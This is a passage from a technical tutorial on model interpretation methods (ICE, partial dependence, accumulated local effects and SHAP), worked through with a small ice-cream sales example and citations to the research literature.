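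The real wine plot was among the most extreme, but it was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones, and Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence modest. The result was much clearer for a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, where the real plot stood out from the 19 artificial ones. The PD curve for the treatment was flat, but in the centred plot, switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically significant amount. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

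*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that, in medical models, curves that differ between patients may reflect noise, overfitting or too little data instead of real differences. The risk is greatest with flexible models, which can fit interactions that do not exist.

An ICE plot also doesn't show which feature is responsible for an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues found the role of alcohol by colouring the curves, which requires guessing which feature to colour by. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues colour the hourly curves of a bike-rental model by whether the day is a working day, and the two daily patterns separate well. They point out that colours help less when several features interact at once.

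### Reading the plots

ICE and PD plots are good for showing the shape of an effect, such as whether the prediction rises, falls, levels off or turns around, and they don't require choosing a step beforehand. They also show the prediction at any value on the grid, for one observation (ICE) or on average (PD).

ICE curves also show thresholds more reliably than the PD curve does. Suppose a model adds 10 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk once blood pressure passes a threshold, and the threshold differs from patient to patient. Each ICE curve then has a single sharp step. The PD curve averages steps at different blood pressures and climbs gradually, so a doctor who looked only at the PD curve would conclude that each additional mmHg adds a little risk.

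The change in a single observation's prediction is harder to read from an ICE plot than the general trend. Löwe and colleagues plot the ICE curves for temperature from their bike-rental forest, one for each of 731 days. The plot clearly shows that predicted rentals rise with temperature up to a point. On one 8 °C day, the forest predicts 2,699 more rentals if the temperature rises by 5 °C, but to get this number from the plot, you would have to pick out that day's curve and compare its heights at 8 °C and 13 °C. Small changes are even harder to see because the vertical axis has to fit all the curves. On an axis from 0 to 8,000 rentals, misjudging each height by 1% of the axis can produce an error of 160 rentals, which is more than the whole effect on a day when the prediction changes by 100.

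Drawing fewer curves makes a plot easier to read, which is why Goldstein and colleagues show only a fraction of the wines, but it may leave out the observation you are interested in. Centring lets you read an effect from a single height only if the observation starts at the base point. In the seller's plot centred at one hour, the height at two hours is the effect of an extra hour on day B. Day C already has two hours of sunshine, so the seller still has to subtract the height at two hours from the height at three to find the effect of an extra hour, which is 12 − 5 = 7 boxes.

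## How ALE averages local changes along a feature

The PD curve for sunshine partly describes days that the seller has never seen. To draw it, the seller combines four amounts of sunshine with zero or one event, but four of the eight pairs are missing from the data: (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 0). PD relies on extrapolation for these pairs. Apley proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a remedy. ALE compares predictions only over short stretches of the feature, close to the observations.

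### Why M-plots mix the effects of features

A simpler way to stay near the data is to average over the conditional distribution. This gives an M-plot, whose height at each value of a feature is the average prediction for the observations with roughly that value. Each of the seller's four days had a different amount of sunshine, so the heights at 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours are the individual predictions for those days, which are 0, 1, 8 and 15 boxes.

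The M-plot rises by 7 boxes from one hour of sunshine to two. But the day with two hours also had an event, while day B, with one hour, did not. Adding an event to day B would raise its prediction from 1 to 3, and adding a second hour of sunshine would then raise it to 8. So 2 of the 7 boxes come from the event and 5 from the sunshine.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this split. They assume that every other feature is a function of xj plus independent noise. The M-plot for xj then equals the ALE curve plus one "accumulated cross effect" for each other feature, up to a constant. To get a cross effect, you multiply the slope of f in the other feature by the rate at which that feature changes with xj, average this product at each value of xj, and add up the averages along the range of xj. The cross effect is zero if the other feature doesn't vary with xj. Grömping knows of no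 scientific recommendation for M-plots and includes them only as an example of an unsuitable tool.

### From local changes to a curve

ALE uses the same nearby observations as an M-plot, but it averages changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For a smooth prediction function, the definition is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[f′j(z, X−j) | Xj = z] dz − c, with z running from z0 to v,

where f′j is the slope of f with respect to xj, z0 is a value at or just below the smallest observed one, and c is the constant that makes the curve average zero over the data. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Take the slopes at the observations with xj = z, average them, and add up these averages from z0 to v.

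This cannot be applied directly to a decision tree, whose predictions are flat between jumps, and few observations share exactly the same value of a feature anyway. Apley therefore estimates the curve from differences over intervals:

1. Divide the range of xj into K intervals with ends z0, z1, …, zK.
2. For each observation, compute the prediction with xj set to the upper end of the observation's own interval and again with xj set to the lower end. Leave its other features alone, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
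3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Starting from zero at z0, add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the average height of the curve over all observations.

In symbols, the average difference in interval m and the height at zk before centring are

Dm = (1/nm)·Σ [f(zm, xi,−j) − f(zm−1, xi,−j)]

g(zk) = D1 + D2 + … + Dk,

where the sum in the first line runs over the nm observations in interval m.

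The subtraction in step 2 removes the other features' own effects. In Apley's example f = x1 + x2², an M-plot for x1 includes, at each value of x1, the average of x2² among observations with that value. In ALE, both predictions contain the same x2², which cancels and leaves only zm − zm−1.

For the seller's model, suppose the interval endpoints are 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours. Each interval includes its upper endpoint, and the first also includes zero.

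| Interval | Days inside | Average local change | Height at upper end | Centred height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 0 hours | | | 0 | −5 |
| 0 to 1 hour | A and B | f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 to 2 hours | C | f(2, 1) − f(1, 1) = 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 hours | D | f(3, 1) − f(2, 1) = 7 | 13 | 8 |

The heights at the four days' hours of sunshine average (0 + 1 + 6 + 13)/4 = 5, which is the number to subtract. (Apley's formula assigns every observation the height at the upper end of its interval. Day A then counts as 1, and the constant becomes 5.25. This lowers the whole curve by a quarter of a box but leaves all the differences the same.)

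From one hour to two, the ALE curve rises by 5 boxes, the PD curve by 4, and day B's own prediction by 3. The ALE rise comes entirely from day C, which had an event and is the only day in that interval. Day B is in the interval below, so ALE uses it only for the change from zero hours to one.

ALE still needs one pair that is missing from the data, (1, 1), because it moves day C down to one hour of sunshine. ALE limits extrapolation to the width of an interval but does not rule it out.

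### Choosing the intervals

Apley places the interval ends at quantiles of the feature, so each interval contains about the same number of observations. The analyst chooses the number of intervals, K. With many narrow intervals, the altered observations stay close to the data and the curve can show fine detail, but each average uses few observations and is noisier.

Very wide intervals bring back the problem that ALE was meant to solve. If the seller used a single interval from 0 to 3 hours, ALE would move all four days across the whole range. Their predictions would change by 9, 9, 15 and 15 boxes, an average of 12. The PD curve rises by the same amount, and both results rely on pairs such as (3, 0) and (0, 1).

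ALE needs two predictions per observation whatever the number of intervals, K, so adding intervals does not make it slower. A PD curve on a grid of 50 values needs 25 times as many predictions. Apley timed both methods on US census data for 30,162 people, using a boosted tree model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. An ALE curve with 500 intervals of about 60 people each took 9 seconds, and a PD curve with 100 grid values took 9 minutes.

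Adding up changes also carries errors along the curve. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Technical Report*, warn that in a related method of their own, which accumulates slopes estimated directly from the data, an error at the left edge affects the entire curve. If the first local change in the seller's table were 2 instead of 1, every later height would be one box higher relative to the starting point, but the rise from one hour to two would still be 5.

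### Categorical features

ALE adds up changes from left to right, so it needs an order even for features that have none, such as a person's occupation. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* describes placing categories next to each other if their observations have similar values on the other features. Moving an observation to a neighbouring category is then less likely to make it unrealistic. The order makes no difference if f is additive in the feature, because every observation's prediction changes by the same amount between two given categories. If there are interactions, a different order can change the result, because the local changes are then averaged over different observations.

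Reordering cannot help when a feature has only two values. The only interval then contains every observation, so ALE gives the same difference as PD. For the seller's events, both methods give 3 boxes, the average of 2·x1 over the four days.

Parr and Wilson use simulated body weights to show what can go wrong. Half of the people were women, half of the women were pregnant, and pregnancy added exactly 40 pounds. They trained a random forest on 2,000 observations, and PD, ALE and SHAP all gave an effect of 30 pounds for pregnancy. The methods summarised the forest's predictions correctly, but all three used predictions for pregnant men, which made up a quarter of the predictions used by PD and ALE.

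### Simulated comparisons with PD

Apley tested ALE on the 200 observations near the line x2 = x1, setting the outcome to x1 + x2² without noise so that the true effects were known. The model was a decision tree with 100 leaves, a size chosen by cross-validation. The ALE curves came close to the true straight line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. The PD curve for x1 was much too high at small values because it averaged in predictions for combinations of a small x1 and a large x2. The data contained no such combinations, and the tree greatly overestimated the outcome for them. The M-plots for the two features looked nearly the same because each mixed the effects of both features.

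In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their cross-validated R² (the share of the outcome's variation that a model accounts for) was between 0.965 and 0.975, against a theoretical value of 0.972. Cross-validation tests a model on observations like those it was trained on, so a good score doesn't show that the predictions behind a PD curve are reliable.

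Parr and Wilson found the same advantage for height in their body-weight data, where each additional inch added 10 pounds. The tallest women were 70 inches and the tallest men 76. When the PD calculation raised a pregnant woman's height above 70 inches, the forest predicted a lower weight for her, because its training data included no pregnant people that tall. The PD curve had a kink at 70 inches, but the ALE curve was straight.

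The true relationships in these tests had no interactions, which is the easiest case for ALE. Grömping used one with an interaction, the function 200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2 from the discussion of PD, and trained random forests on 2,000 simulated observations. In the hardest case, the features had a correlation of −0.9 and the forest considered one randomly chosen feature at each split. This forest had an R² of 95.3% on the training data, but its mean squared error over an even grid of feature values was 336, compared with 0.04 for a linear model that included the product term. The PD curve for x2 was almost flat. The ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range, where most of the data were, and fell slightly towards the ends. Neither curve matched the one its method should have produced, but the ALE curve was closer to the true effect where there were data.

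### When PD and ALE agree

Liu and colleagues prove that PD and ALE curves have the same shape, and differ only by a constant, in two cases.

In the first case, the features are independent. The observations near any value of xj then have the same mix of other features as the whole data set, so averaging over either group gives the same result. M-plots also agree with PD and ALE. Grömping uses this agreement to approximate PD curves with little computation. Shuffling the feature's values among the observations removes its correlation with the other features, so an ALE curve computed from the shuffled data is close to the PD curve. This approximation needs the same kind of unrealistic observations as PD.

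In the second case, f is additive. For the curve of a single feature xj, f only has to be additive in xj, meaning that a given change in xj has the same effect on every observation. The two methods then agree no matter how strongly the features are correlated.

The second condition applies to the trained model, not to the process that produced the data. In Apley's first test, the true relationship was additive, but the PD and ALE curves differed because the tree had learned a different relationship in the regions without data.

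PD and ALE curves are often close on real data, even though neither condition holds exactly. They were nearly identical for the census model. Grömping compared them for the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine size, weight and horsepower are strongly correlated, and found them fairly similar for a random forest. The curves for horsepower differed more for a linear model with product terms. Such a model predicts large interaction effects for unusual cars, for example those with high horsepower and a small engine, and these predictions affect PD but not ALE.

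### Interactions between correlated features

PD and ALE can differ even if every prediction is correct. In Grömping's function, the ICE curves for x2 are straight lines whose slopes increase with x1, and the PD curve has the average slope, 0.5. The ALE curve depends on the correlation between the features:

- With a correlation of −0.9, it is 2.3·x2 − 0.018·x2² plus a constant.
- With no correlation, it is 0.5·x2 plus a constant, the same as PD.
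- With a correlation of 0.9, it is −1.3·x2 + 0.018·x2² plus a constant.

When the correlation is negative, observations with a low x2 tend to have a high x1, so their ICE curves are steep. The slope of the ALE curve falls from 0.86 at x2 = 40 to 0.14 at x2 = 60. With the positive correlation, it rises from 0.14 to 0.86. The prediction function is the same each time, and all its ICE curves are straight lines.

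Grömping concludes that ALE wrongly puts part of the interaction into the effect of a single feature, and therefore calls the method "defective". Apley discusses the same behaviour for f = x1·x2, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The PD curve for x1 is flat. The slope of f with respect to x1 is x2, which averages ρ·z among observations with x1 = z, so the ALE curve is the parabola ρ·x1²/2 plus a constant. Apley argues that the parabola may be more revealing if ρ is large and positive, because raising x1 then tends to raise the prediction where x1 is positive and lower it where x1 is negative. But he considers the debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret the effect of one feature alone when there is a strong interaction (ALE has a second version for pairs of features). Grömping replies that the same argument would excuse M-plots for including the effects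 of other features.

In the lemonade model, predictions rise by two bottles per hour of sunshine on days without an event and fall by two on days with one. The local changes in the three intervals are 2, −2 and −2, so the ALE curve has heights of 0, 2, 0 and −2 and peaks at one hour of sunshine. The model doesn't predict this peak for any individual day, so the seller would be wrong to conclude from the curve that a little sun is best for lemonade sales. Each local change is still correct for the days in its interval. A little more sun would raise the prediction on the dull days and lower it on the sunny ones, which the flat PD curve doesn't show.

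The ice-cream curve has the same problem, although it is harder to see. Between 0 and 3 hours, the curve rises by 13 boxes, which is the sum of changes for different days: 1 for A and B, 5 for C and 7 for D. Over the same range, the model predicts a rise of 9 without an event and 15 with one, and the PD curve rises by 12, the average of these over the four days. An ALE curve is therefore most reliable for describing small changes near a given value. It can safely be read from one end to the other as the path of a single observation only if the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features.

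Grömping recommends showing PD plots together with ICE curves, with a point marking each observation's actual value to show which parts of the curves are supported by data. If features are strongly correlated, the analyst can draw a separate PD curve for each group of observations and stop it where the group's data end. For the ice-cream model, the curve for days without an event would run from 0 boxes at zero hours to 1 box at one hour, and the curve for days with an event would run from 8 boxes at two hours to 15 at three. These curves don't require pairs of feature values absent from the data, but they don't show the change from one hour to two.

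### Measuring importance with ALE

An ALE curve can also give an importance score. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* uses the variance of the curve's heights over the data. For sunshine in the ice-cream model, the variance is (25 + 16 + 1 + 64)/4 = 26.5, and its square root is about 5.1 boxes.

Because the score comes from an average curve, it can miss interactions. The paper's main contribution is a second score that keeps the local changes of individual observations separate. This total score is the variance of several curves taken together, each made by joining one local change from every interval. The paper proves that the total score is never smaller than the first score and that the two are equal only if f is additive in the feature, so a large difference between them is a sign of interaction.

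The result depends on which local changes are joined. The simplest rule ranks them by size within each interval, then joins the largest with the largest and so on. This makes random errors in a random forest's predictions look like an interaction, because the largest errors all end up in one curve. Another rule joins changes from observations with similar values on the other features, especially features that seem to interact with the one being studied. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, one feature had no interactions, so its first score and total score should have been equal. For a random forest, the first score was 1.22, while the total score was 1.77 with the ranking rule and 1.24 with the other rule.

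The paper also repeats Apley's neural-network test with 100 new data sets and compares the importance of the two features, which should be about 0.29 and 0.30. The worst SHAP-based scores were 0.69 and 0.005, while the most unequal ALE scores were 0.20 and 0.38. Both methods were close to the correct values on average, but ALE varied less from one data set to the next. ALE was also much faster. In the paper's larger examples, the total ALE score took about 3 seconds per feature, and the SHAP-based score took between 12 and 40 minutes.

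For a neural network trained on 17,333 hours of bike rentals, the working-day feature had a first score of only 0.09 but a total score of 0.56, the second highest total of the ten features. Its strongest interaction was with the hour of the day.

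## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

The model predicts one box for day B, five below the average of six. SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides this whole difference among the features, so the seller can see how much of the shortfall comes from the dull weather and how much from the lack of an event. ICE, PD and ALE curves show how predictions vary with sunshine, but they don't give this breakdown. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and according to *midr* it is the most widely used interpretation method in practice. Its central rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a fair way for players to divide a payoff they have earned together.

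### Coalitions of known features

In SHAP, the features are the players, and a coalition is a set S of features whose values are known. The coalition's value, v(S), is the average prediction given those values. This is the average prediction for the data when no features are known and the observation's own prediction when all of them are.

Between these extremes, f still needs a number for every input, so something has to stand in for the unknown features. Most software uses marginal averaging. It keeps the observation's values for the features in S, takes the others from each of n rows of data in turn, and averages the predictions:

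v(S) = (1/n)·Σ f(xS, xi,−S).

These n rows are the background data. The formula is the same as for partial dependence, as Herbinger, Wright and colleagues note, so the value of knowing only day B's sunshine is the height of the PD curve at one hour. With the seller's four days as background data, the coalition values for day B are:

| Known features | Predictions to average | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
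| None | 0, 1, 8, 15 | 6 |
| Sunshine (x1 = 1) | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Events (x2 = 0) | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 3.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose someone reveals the features one at a time. If sunshine comes first, the average prediction falls from 6 to 2, and learning that there is no event lowers it to 1. Sunshine then accounts for −4 boxes and events for −1. If events come first, the average falls from 6 to 3.5 and then to 1, which is −2.5 for each feature. The order matters because the features interact, and nothing in the model favours one order over the other. Shapley's rule is to average over all orders:

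- Sunshine: (−4 − 2.5)/2 = −3.25
- Events: (−1 − 2.5)/2 = −1.75

They add up to −5, the difference between day B's prediction and the average prediction. The sum always equals this difference, because every order of adding the features starts at the average prediction and ends at the observation's own prediction.

For p features, the SHAP value of feature j is

φj = Σ [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p!]·[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

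where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out feature j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature j adds to the coalition. The first is the share of all p! orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, for example, j comes first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and it follows each of the other two features alone in a sixth.

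PD curves do not divide the difference completely. The centred PD curve for sunshine is −3 at one hour, and the one for events is −1.5 at zero events. These values add up to −4.5, which leaves half a box unexplained because neither curve fully captures the interaction.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) list in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. The shares must add up to the total. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get zero. If two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of that player's shares in the two original games. Lundberg and Lee prove a similar uniqueness theorem for SHAP. One of their conditions is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as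 much to every coalition as before, that feature's SHAP value must not fall.

### The same day with conditional averaging

The uniqueness theorem takes the coalition values as given and does not determine how to compute them. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) with conditional averaging and use marginal averaging only as an approximation, which is exact if the features are independent, unlike those in the seller's data.

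*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simple way to calculate the conditional version for a small data set. You keep only the rows that match the observation on the known features and average their predictions. Only day B has one hour of sunshine, so the average when only sunshine is known is 1. Days A and B both have no event, so the average when only events are known is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

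| | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 6 | 6 |
| Value with sunshine known | 2 | 1 |
| Value with events known | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of sunshine | −3.25 | −2.25 |
| SHAP value of events | −1.75 | −2.75 |

Both versions divide the same −5 boxes, but they differ in which feature they rank higher. With conditional averaging, learning that there is no event also suggests that the day is dull, because both days without an event were dull. The expected prediction drops by 5.5 boxes, and SHAP attributes the whole drop to events, even though part of it comes from the lack of the sunshine that usually accompanies them. Learning afterwards that day B had one hour of sun raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, because the other day without an event had none.

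Marginal averaging treats the event and the weather as independent, but it needs predictions for three of the pairs that are missing from the data.

### Arguments for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal averaging in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Their simplest example has the prediction function f = x1 and a second feature, x2, that always equals x1. Both are 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal averaging assigns the whole 0.5 to x1, while conditional averaging gives each feature 0.25, even though f does not depend on x2.

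Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers entering f cause the number that comes out, regardless of how sunshine relates to events in the world. To find the contribution of some inputs, you set them to the observation's values and let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do, which is marginal averaging. The researchers therefore consider it a mistake to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, and objects that conditional averaging creates causal effects out of correlation.

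Aas and colleagues had proposed that improvement. They treat marginal averaging as an approximation that can give very wrong explanations when features are strongly dependent, even for a linear model. They developed several ways to estimate the conditional distribution instead, an appealing approach because it avoids extrapolation.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, calls the choice a "catch-22". Their example against marginal averaging is a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and varying the third almost always produces an impossible observation. They also describe how someone could exploit this weakness by building a model that discriminates illegally among real people but behaves fairly on the artificial observations, so that the SHAP values make it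 look fair.

Kumar and colleagues argue against conditional averaging by showing that adding a redundant feature changes the result. Suppose the seller's data also include the number of event permits, which always equals the number of events. The conditional SHAP value of sunshine for day B changes from −2.25 to −1.33, and events and permits get −1.83 each, even though the predictions for all four days stay the same. With marginal averaging, permits would get zero and the other two values would not change, as long as f doesn't use the permits.

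Matching rows also works badly when features take many different values. If none of an observation's values occurs in any other row, knowing any single feature leaves only that observation to average over. Each feature then gets the same SHAP value, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with data for 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that uses only three of ten features. Conditional averaging gave non-zero SHAP values to the seven unused features, and adding a little noise to the data would make all ten SHAP values identical. Counting close rows as matches avoids this, but the SHAP values then depend on how close the rows must be.

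Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version suits a different purpose. Their example for marginal averaging is a logistic regression that a lender uses to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average applicant's values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed, because for a linear function the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change that such a replacement makes, but it still shows that the marginal version is more useful to an applicant who wants to lower their predicted risk.

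An example that favours conditional averaging used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes the model had left out. A biologist looking for genes to test would want this, but could also get it by training an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and then using marginal SHAP values.

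Conditional values can also reveal a proxy for a feature the model does not use. In the same paper, a model of five-year mortality did not use body mass index, but conditional averaging still gave body mass index credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor might want to know about such a proxy if the unused feature were ethnicity.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice between marginal and conditional averaging unsettled, and reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, use marginal averaging by default. The seller's marginal values of −3.25 and −1.75 describe how the formula reaches its prediction for day B, while the conditional values describe how much each piece of information would change the seller's expectation of that prediction.

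### Linear models and the sign of a SHAP value

For a linear model with intercept θ0 and coefficients θj, marginal averaging leads to a simple formula. Let μj be the mean of feature j in the background data. Averaging a linear function over an unknown feature has the same effect as setting that feature to its mean. A coalition's value is therefore θ0 plus θj·xj for each known feature and θj·μj for each unknown one. When feature j joins, θj·μj becomes θj·xj and every other term stays the same. The coalition's value changes by θj·(xj − μj) whichever features are already in it, so the average over all orders is

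φj = θj·(xj − μj).

The starting point is the average prediction, θ0 + θ1·μ1 + … + θp·μp. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives it as the intercept θ0 alone, which is correct only if the other terms add up to zero. Aas and colleagues give the full expression.)

In the rent model, each square metre adds 12 to the predicted rent. If the average flat has 70 square metres, the SHAP value of floor area is −120 for a flat of 60 square metres, 0 for one of 70 and +120 for one of 80. One more square metre would still add 12 to the prediction for all three. The first value is negative because the flat is smaller than average, not because more floor area lowers the predicted rent. The SHAP value is zero at the mean however large the coefficient is, so a value of zero doesn't mean that floor area has no effect.

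Janzing and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, because a feature at its mean has not contributed to the prediction's distance from the average. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines researchers who read SHAP values as marginal effects, and suggests dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. In a linear model, this gives the feature's coefficient, except at the mean, where both numbers are zero. It doesn't work for the ice-cream model. Day B has half an hour less sunshine than average, so the result is −3.25/−0.5 = 6.5 boxes per hour, but one more hour of sunshine adds only 3 boxes to that day's prediction.

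The linear formula also depends on the scale of the output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares SHAP values on the two output scales of a logistic regression. On the log-odds scale, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature and grows with that feature's distance from its mean, while on the probability scale it depends on the values of all the features.

Conditional averaging spreads credit across correlated features, even in a linear model. Chen and colleagues use the function f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, whose features have mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the prediction at (1, 1, 1). Marginal averaging gives SHAP values of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ and x1 is independent of both, conditional averaging gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As the correlation approaches 1, the last two values both approach 2.5.

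### Choosing the background data

The background data determine the average against which SHAP compares a prediction. If the seller uses only the two days without an event as background data, the average prediction is 0.5 and the prediction for day B is half a box above it. The SHAP value for sunshine changes from −3.25 to +0.5, and the value for events becomes zero. Day B is a poor day compared with all four days but the better of the two without an event.

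SHAP can also use a single reference observation. The SHAP values then divide the difference between two predictions, which is useful when several features change at once. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally alter the result. If all features of the reference are zero, as on day A, sunshine gets +1 for day B and events get 0. If the reference is the average day, with 1.5 hours of sunshine and half an event, sunshine gets −1.5 and events get −1.25.

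Large data sets make the calculation slow, so analysts often use a smaller background. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the way they reduce it matters. A random sample of rows gives an estimate of the SHAP values for the full data. Replacing the rows with the centres of a few clusters changes the background distribution and therefore the quantity being estimated. Summarising the seller's four days by two cluster centres, (0.5, 0) and (2.5, 1), lowers the average prediction from 6 to 5.75. The SHAP values for day B become −3 and −1.75, and more computation would not recover the original values.

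### Exact and approximate computation

An exact calculation needs the values of all 2^p coalitions, which is four for the seller, 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Each value may require a prediction for every row of the background data. Aas and colleagues consider the exact calculation infeasible for more than about ten features.

One shortcut is to sample some of the orders in which features become known. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples coalitions instead. This works because SHAP values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. Each coalition is one data point, the inputs are 1 for known features and 0 for unknown ones, and the outcome is the coalition's value. Very small and nearly complete coalitions have the largest weights. Most of the others have so little weight that a sample is usually enough.

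TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through all the coalitions, but it needs a way to handle splits on features whose values are unknown. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) compares three solutions: following the branch for a single reference value, weighting the branches by the share of training observations that took each one, and using the full background data. It finds that using the full background data is the most accurate for marginal averaging. The branch weights capture some of the dependence between features, but Aas and colleagues found that they can be highly inaccurate as a substitute for conditional averaging.

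### SHAP dependence plots

A SHAP value describes one feature of one observation. To see a feature's effect over the whole data set, one can plot its SHAP value for every observation against its observed value. This is a SHAP dependence plot. For sunshine in the ice-cream model, with marginal averaging, it has four points:

| Hours of sunshine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | −4.75 | −3.25 | 0.75 | 7.25 |
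| Centred PD | −5 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

The points lie close to the centred PD curve, and in an additive model they would lie exactly on it. If f is a sum of separate functions gj(xj), revealing feature j replaces the average of gj with gj(xj) in every coalition, so the SHAP value is gj(xj) minus that average. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) shows that this result requires only the plotted feature to be additive, so the other features may interact with one another.

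When the feature does interact with others, observations with the same feature value can have different SHAP values, and the points scatter vertically. Two hours of sunshine have a SHAP value of 0.75 on day C, which had an event, and would have 0.25 on a day without one. As with ICE curves, colouring the points by a second feature may reveal the source of the scatter. *midr* recommends some form of smoothing to turn the points into a curve.

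*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a model must be additive for the plot to show what would happen if an observation moved along the horizontal axis. In other models, a change in one feature also changes the SHAP values of the others. The seller's plot rises by 4 boxes from one hour of sun to two. But if day B had a second hour of sun, its SHAP value for sunshine would rise by 3.5 and its SHAP value for events would fall by 0.5, so its prediction would rise by only 3. In a medical example from the same paper, the curve of one patient's predictions at different ages looks very different from the SHAP plot for age.

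### Why this prediction is below average

SHAP is well suited to explaining why a prediction is above or below average. If the seller's supplier asks why the order for day B is five boxes smaller than usual, the seller can answer that the weather accounts for 3.25 boxes and the lack of an event for 1.75. The contributions add up to the whole difference, even for a model with hundreds of interacting features. Janzing and colleagues find such explanations particularly interesting for outliers, whose predictions are far from the average.

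LIME explains a prediction relative to similar cases. In an example from Aas and colleagues, SHAP divides up the difference between a driver's predicted probability of crashing and the average for all drivers, while LIME starts from an average for similar drivers. They also cite Lundberg and Lee's finding that people's own explanations of simple models agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME.

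Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values can explain why a prediction differs from the average, but they doubt that people usually want to know this. They mainly criticize the argument that SHAP must be right because it is the only method that satisfies its axioms. This uniqueness depends on the axiom about adding two games, which they say has little meaning outside additive models. They quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

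The axioms don't guarantee that a feature's SHAP value reflects how much the prediction changes when the feature does. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of zero, the average prediction is zero unless all the features are known, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if f = x1·x2, with x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and both SHAP values are 0.5. But one more unit of x2 adds 10 to the prediction, while one more unit of x1 adds 0.1.

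Chen and colleagues reply that SHAP is meaningful as long as the version suits the application. This answers the complaint that there are two versions, but not the complaint about products, because the features in that example are independent, so the two versions agree. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) defend Shapley's formula differently in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. They report classifiers for which even exact SHAP values rank features with no influence on a prediction above the most influential ones. They attribute this to the usual coalition values and propose new ones, based on which features are enough to guarantee the prediction.

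Kumar and colleagues also note that people usually ask for one particular comparison, while a SHAP value averages many. Day B's −3.25 for sunshine averages two comparisons of one hour of sun with the usual weather. The difference is −4 when we don't know whether there is an event and −2.5 for days without one. The seller can't learn from either number what another hour of sunshine would do.

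## How marginal effects measure a chosen change

The seller can find out what another hour of sunshine would do on day B by subtracting the model's prediction for (1, 0) from its prediction for (2, 0), which gives 4 − 1 = 3 boxes. This difference is a forward marginal effect (FME). In economics, "marginal effect" more often means the slope of the prediction function, which is 2 boxes per hour for day B. People often mistake the slope for the difference.

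### From econometrics to machine learning

Economists and sociologists turned to marginal effects because the coefficients of models such as logistic regression are hard to interpret. *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions* (Williams, 2012) predicts diabetes from survey data on 10,335 people. The coefficient of age is 0.059 on the log-odds scale, which means little to most readers. The predicted probability of diabetes is easier to understand. For someone who is average in other respects, it is 0.6% at age 20 and 11% at age 70.

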